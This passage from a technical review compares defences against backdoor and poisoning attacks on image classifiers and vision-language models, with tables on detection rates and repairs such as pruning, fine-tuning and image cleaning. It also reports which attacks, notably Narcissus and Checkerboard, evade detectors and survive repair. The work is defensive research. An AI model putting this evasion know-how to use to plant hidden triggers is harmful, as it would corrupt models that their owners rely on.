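| Plain stamp, 5% | 71.68% | 73.28% | 76.97% | 82.70% | 82.31% | 84.02% |
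| Plain stamp, 10% | 52.08% | 56.78% | 52.27% | 71.93% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

The strongest-feature detector worked in all four tests, but it lowered clean accuracy by two to three points. Spectral signatures and inverse self-paced learning did slightly better against the label-consistent attack and lowered accuracy less. The strongest-feature detector was clearly better only against the plain stamp at the higher poisoning rate, 10%. This figure may be a share of the target class, because 10% of the training set would be the whole target class. Clean accuracy also stayed at 87%, without the loss that Turner and colleagues saw when they stamped a whole class.

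In a dirty-label test with 5% of the data poisoned, the assumption failed at first. The networks learned all they would from half of the poisons, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's strength was close to zero. Training on smaller subsets solved the problem. A trigger that needs very few poisons could cause the same problem. Checkerboard, for example, got most of its effect from one poisoned image, and a random half of the training set would usually contain about ten of the 20 poisoned images.

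Reflections and objects are harder to judge than the stamps in these tests. A detector might correctly find every photograph with a reflection, but this would not establish that an attacker put the reflections there. The owner could remove all these photographs anyway, which should weaken Refool but would also discard some good ones. A detector that removes images with the strongest feature might also discard valuable data, such as pictures of a rare dog breed. Khaddaj and colleagues give such a breed as an example of a strong feature, because each new picture of it helps the model a great deal.

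Having a person examine the group and compare it with other classes would be safer. Real reflections should appear in photographs of many different signs or people, while Refool adds them to only one class. This too is an assumption about the data, but a plausible one. The check would not help against Dao and colleagues' physical attack, which uses an ordinary object as the trigger but puts faint noise in the training photographs instead of that object. The noise is not a natural feature, so a test for artificial patterns might find it.

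### Looking for a trigger in the finished model

An owner without the training data can search the model for signs of a trigger. Neural Cleanse does this by looking for the smallest change that makes images of other classes look like class t to the model. It uses a mask m, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern p to put there:

minimise over m and p: the average of L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ × (size of m)

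A backdoor should act as a shortcut, so the target class should need an unusually small mask. A class's anomaly index is the distance between its mask size and the median size, divided by 1.48 times the median deviation. An index above 2 counts as a detection. For example, if the median size is 100 and the median deviation is 10, a class with a mask of size 40 has an index of 60/14.8, or about 4.

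In *Reflection Backdoor*, Neural Cleanse gave Refool models an anomaly index below its detection threshold of 2 on all five datasets. It also flagged no class in a Narcissus model. Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger fits in a small mask, but both of these triggers spread over the whole image.

BTI-DBF tries to separate the object's features from those of a possible trigger. On Checkerboard models, the trigger it reconstructed produced no dominant class. For each class, MM-BD searches for any input that maximises that class's lead over the next-highest class, rather than for a trigger that works on real images. A backdoor tends to make the target class's maximum lead unusually large. For the Checkerboard model on CIFAR-10, the target class's maximum lead was 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96. The p-value was 0.99, and detection requires a value below 0.05.

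One weakness of MM-BD is that a class with distinctive natural features can also achieve a large lead. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, address this by suppressing each class's natural features during the search. (This is a different group from Checkerboard's.)

For example, suppose a linear model has natural features along the first axis and the trigger along the second. A clean class with strong natural features has weights (5, 0), and the backdoored class has weights (3, 2). For an input of length 1, the highest possible score is the length of the weight vector, which is 5 for the clean class and √13, or about 3.6, for the backdoored class. A detector that looks for the class with the highest score would therefore flag the clean class. If the input must be at right angles to the natural features,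 only the second axis remains, and the highest scores are 0 for the clean class and 2 for the backdoored class.

Deep networks do not separate features so neatly, so the method adds a penalty. It uses ten clean images per class to learn a mask vₜ that selects the internal features important to class t. For a candidate input z, it then minimises

−(lead of class t on z) + λ × average of max(0, cos(φ(z), vₜ · φ(x)))

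over clean images x of class t. The penalty is high when z resembles the class's natural features, so the search has to find some other way to produce a large lead.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis trained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each attack and ran the detector five times on each model. They counted a detection only if the detector also identified the target class.

| Attack | MM-BD | MM-BD with orthogonalization |
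|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent, 5% of training set | 30% | 76% |
| Label-consistent, 10% of training set | 78% | 100% |
| Refool | 76% | 94% |
| Narcissus | 16% | 56% |
| Sine wave | 100% | 100% |

False alarms on ten clean models fell from 14% to 4%. This is strong evidence that some clean-label backdoors, including Refool, which Neural Cleanse had missed, leave detectable traces in a model. But the label-consistent tests poisoned half or all of the target class. The method's performance also depends on the detector it modifies. Adding it to Neural Cleanse raised the detection rate for the label-consistent attack only from 0% to 4%.

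Narcissus remains the hardest attack to detect, perhaps because it aligns its trigger with the features that the method suppresses. The improvement from 16% to 56% suggests that this alignment is incomplete. Some of Narcissus's success may also come from fooling unpoisoned models directly, which would involve no backdoor to detect.

Source-specific attacks, which redirect images from only one class, could be even harder to detect. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the improved detector found WaNet, which warps images, 88% of the time when the attack redirected every class but 20% of the time when it redirected only one. These tests used wrong labels, not clean ones. Sleeper Agent and the physical-object attack also redirect a single class.

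The same study tested a dirty-label attack, which used a faint chessboard trigger on wrongly labelled images. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 250 images, even the original MM-BD detected this attack every time, although it missed the Checkerboard attack. The dirty-label trigger was fainter than Checkerboard's (3/255 compared with 10/255), so visibility does not explain the difference. The number of poisoned images and their labels are more likely reasons. Detection of the dirty-label attack was unreliable on other data, with a rate of 10% on German traffic signs.

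Vision-language models answer in sentences, so comparing a lead for each class does not work directly. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, look instead for a word that the model tends to invent. They add noise to an image to weaken the visual evidence, then exaggerate the difference between the model's predictions for the noisy and original images. If ℓ is the score for a possible next word, the new score is

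(1 + λ) × ℓ(noisy image) − λ × ℓ(original image)

The defence runs on 100 clean pictures and collects the words that appear under this procedure but not under one that discourages the model from making things up. If the most common of these words appears far more often than the next, that suggests a backdoor, because poisoning may have made the model unusually likely to produce the attacker's word.

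Guo and colleagues report more than 90% accuracy in tests with six attacks and three models. They focus on attacks that change labels and did not test their suggestions for clean-label attacks. The method probably would not work unchanged on clean-label attacks, because when the attacker's word correctly describes every poisoned picture, training does less to teach the model to produce that word when a picture shows something else.

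### Repairing the model

An owner who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues training on clean images in the hope that the model forgets the trigger. Liu and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs with 10% of the clean training data. The label-consistent attack's success rate fell from 78.3% to 20% after one pass through the data, and the sine-wave attack's fell from 73.0% to 25% after four passes. Refool's success rate was still above 60% after 15 passes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its use of reflections, which are natural features that a network does not easily forget.

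This was a mild repair because it retrained only the last layer and used a hundredth of the original training's starting learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. The earlier layers, which presumably detect the reflections, did not change. The test is good evidence that Refool is harder to remove than the other two attacks, but it doesn't show that Refool would survive fine-tuning of the whole network at a higher learning rate.

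Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger. Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer. The success rate of the label-consistent attack fell from 76% to 8.3% after they removed 60% of the neurons, and that of the sine-wave attack fell from 73% to 16.5% after they removed 50%. Refool kept a much higher success rate than either until they had removed 80%. If a network uses the same neurons for reflections as for ordinary edges and shapes, pruning will not remove those neurons, because they are active on clean images.

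The Narcissus paper tested pruning combined with fine-tuning on 1,000 clean images, and tried higher learning rates. The highest rate that left the model usable lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.10% to 90.8%, and any higher rate reduced the model to random guessing. The paper suggests that the trigger activates much the same neurons as real birds, so removing the backdoor would also harm the model's recognition of birds.

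They also tested I-BAU, which alternates between finding a pattern δ that causes errors and training the model to resist it:

minimise over θ: the maximum over δ of the average of L(f(x + δ), y)

I-BAU removes most all-to-one backdoors in a single round. It worked better than pruning against Narcissus, but its results were unstable and some of the backdoor remained after 100 rounds. The patterns it found began to resemble real objects, and clean accuracy fell as the model learned to ignore them. I-BAU also trains the model to resist adversarial patterns in general, which could reduce any part of Narcissus's success that does not come from poisoning.

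Anti-Backdoor Learning works during training. It assumes that a network learns poisoned images unusually fast, so it sets aside the images with the lowest early losses and later trains the network to get them wrong. The method suits dirty-label attacks with an easily learned trigger. In the Narcissus test with 25 poisons, it set aside 500 images, of which only three were birds and none were poisoned. With 250 poisons, it set aside three of them. The network therefore had to unlearn mostly clean images.

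FT-SAM, which Yang and colleagues tested on Checkerboard, fine-tunes the model on 5% clean data. It optimises for parameters that still work well after small changes, and concentrates on neurons with unusually large weights, which are assumed to carry the backdoor. The table compares the main repairs. Its "before" figures for Narcissus under Anti-Backdoor Learning come from the model after the early stage of training.

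| Attack and data | Defence | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | Pruning and fine-tuning | 95.34% | 95.0% | 97.10% | 90.8% |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | Anti-Backdoor Learning | 89.54% | 83.27% | 100% | 98.47% |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10, 250 poisons | Anti-Backdoor Learning | 89.41% | 75.31% | 100% | 100% |
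| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10 | FT-SAM | 94.24% | 94.54% | 95.72% | 94.81% |
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10 | Anti-Backdoor Learning | 94.24% | 91.37% | 95.72% | 97.63% |
| Checkerboard, ImageNet subset | FT-SAM | 69.94% | 69.85% | 83.76% | 83.51% |
| Checkerboard, ImageNet subset | Anti-Backdoor Learning | 69.94% | 67.83% | 83.76% | 84.39% |

None of these repairs came close to removing either attack. FT-SAM had almost no effect, and Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. Using Anti-Backdoor Learning as a precaution can also lower accuracy when the data is unpoisoned, as it did by about four points in the Narcissus test.

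The Checkerboard results are clearer evidence than the Narcissus results that repair failed. A successful repair should have lowered Checkerboard's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to the clean-model baseline of about 5%, whereas the baseline for Narcissus is unknown.

### Cleaning the images

The owner can also process the images to weaken any trigger, without changing the model's design. Liu and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the type of trigger, which is a large advantage. They cleaned the poisoned training data and retrained the model. For the sine-wave attack, they subtracted the exact pattern. For the label-consistent attack, they used a standard denoising method, and for Refool, they used a neural network that removes reflections from photographs.

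| Dataset | Label-consistent: before | After | Sine wave: before | After | Refool: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | 78.03% | 18.18% | 73.26% | 17.29% | 91.67% | 85.01% |
| Belgian signs | 46.25% | 8.33% | 51.86% | 0.88% | 85.70% | 77.78% |
| Chinese signs | 63.63% | 11.52% | 57.39% | 6.10% | 91.70% | 83.09% |
| Celebrity faces | 78.67% | 31.74% | 69.01% | 8.34% | 81.30% | 68.42% |
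| ImageNet subset, ResNet-34 | 55.38% | 17.69% | 63.84% | 8.45% | 82.11% | 36.93% |
| ImageNet subset, DenseNet-121 | 67.43% | 12.93% | 68.00% | 7.37% | 75.16% | 28.07% |

Refool resisted cleaning well on signs and faces but lost more than half its success on ImageNet photographs, so the small drop on German signs is not representative of all images. Liu and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet photographs contain more natural noise, which weakens every kind of trigger. Alternatively, the reflection remover may work better on ordinary scenes than on close-ups of signs and faces.

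The comparison with the sine wave is also uneven, because the defender could subtract the sine wave exactly but had to estimate which parts of a photograph were reflections. The results show how well 2020 tools removed reflections, and a better tool might remove more of them.

Liu and colleagues also tried general-purpose cleaning on test images. JPEG compression, a smoothing method and reducing the number of colour levels left Refool's success rate between 89.84% and 91.01%, with little change in clean accuracy. Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, lowered the success rate to 87.08%. Liu and colleagues label these results as coming from the Chinese sign dataset, but the figures without a defence match those for the German one.

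With image quilting, which rebuilds each picture from small patches of clean images, the attack's success rate was 89.09%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.30% to 11.35%. The success rate may not show that the backdoor still worked. If the researchers counted every wrong answer as a success, as their published code does, a model this inaccurate would score almost 89% without any trigger.

Checkerboard is much easier to remove from an image, because its fine pattern cancels out when neighbouring pixels are mixed. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours, and σ sets how much weight the neighbours receive. On a checkerboard, each pixel's four nearest neighbours have the opposite sign, so blurring leaves only about 1% of the pattern's strength with σ = 1 and about a third with σ = 0.5.

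Yang and colleagues' results fit this calculation. With a blur of σ = 0.5, the attack success rate stayed at 95.97% on CIFAR-10 and 80.26% on the ImageNet subset. With σ = 1 or 2, it fell to nearly zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 9.68% and 12.53% on the ImageNet subset. A blur this strong also removes fine detail that a classifier might need, especially from small images.

A defender who suspects this exact trigger can estimate how much checkerboard an image contains and subtract it. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack's success rate to 50.04% and kept clean accuracy at 94.72%. On the ImageNet subset, the success rate fell to 53.30% and clean accuracy stayed at 69.12%. Strong blur worked better than subtracting the known pattern, probably because the photograph's own texture can distort the estimate. Altered versions of both Checkerboard and Narcissus regained much of their ability to get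 past defences aimed at fine detail, so these defences may not stop an attacker who expects them.
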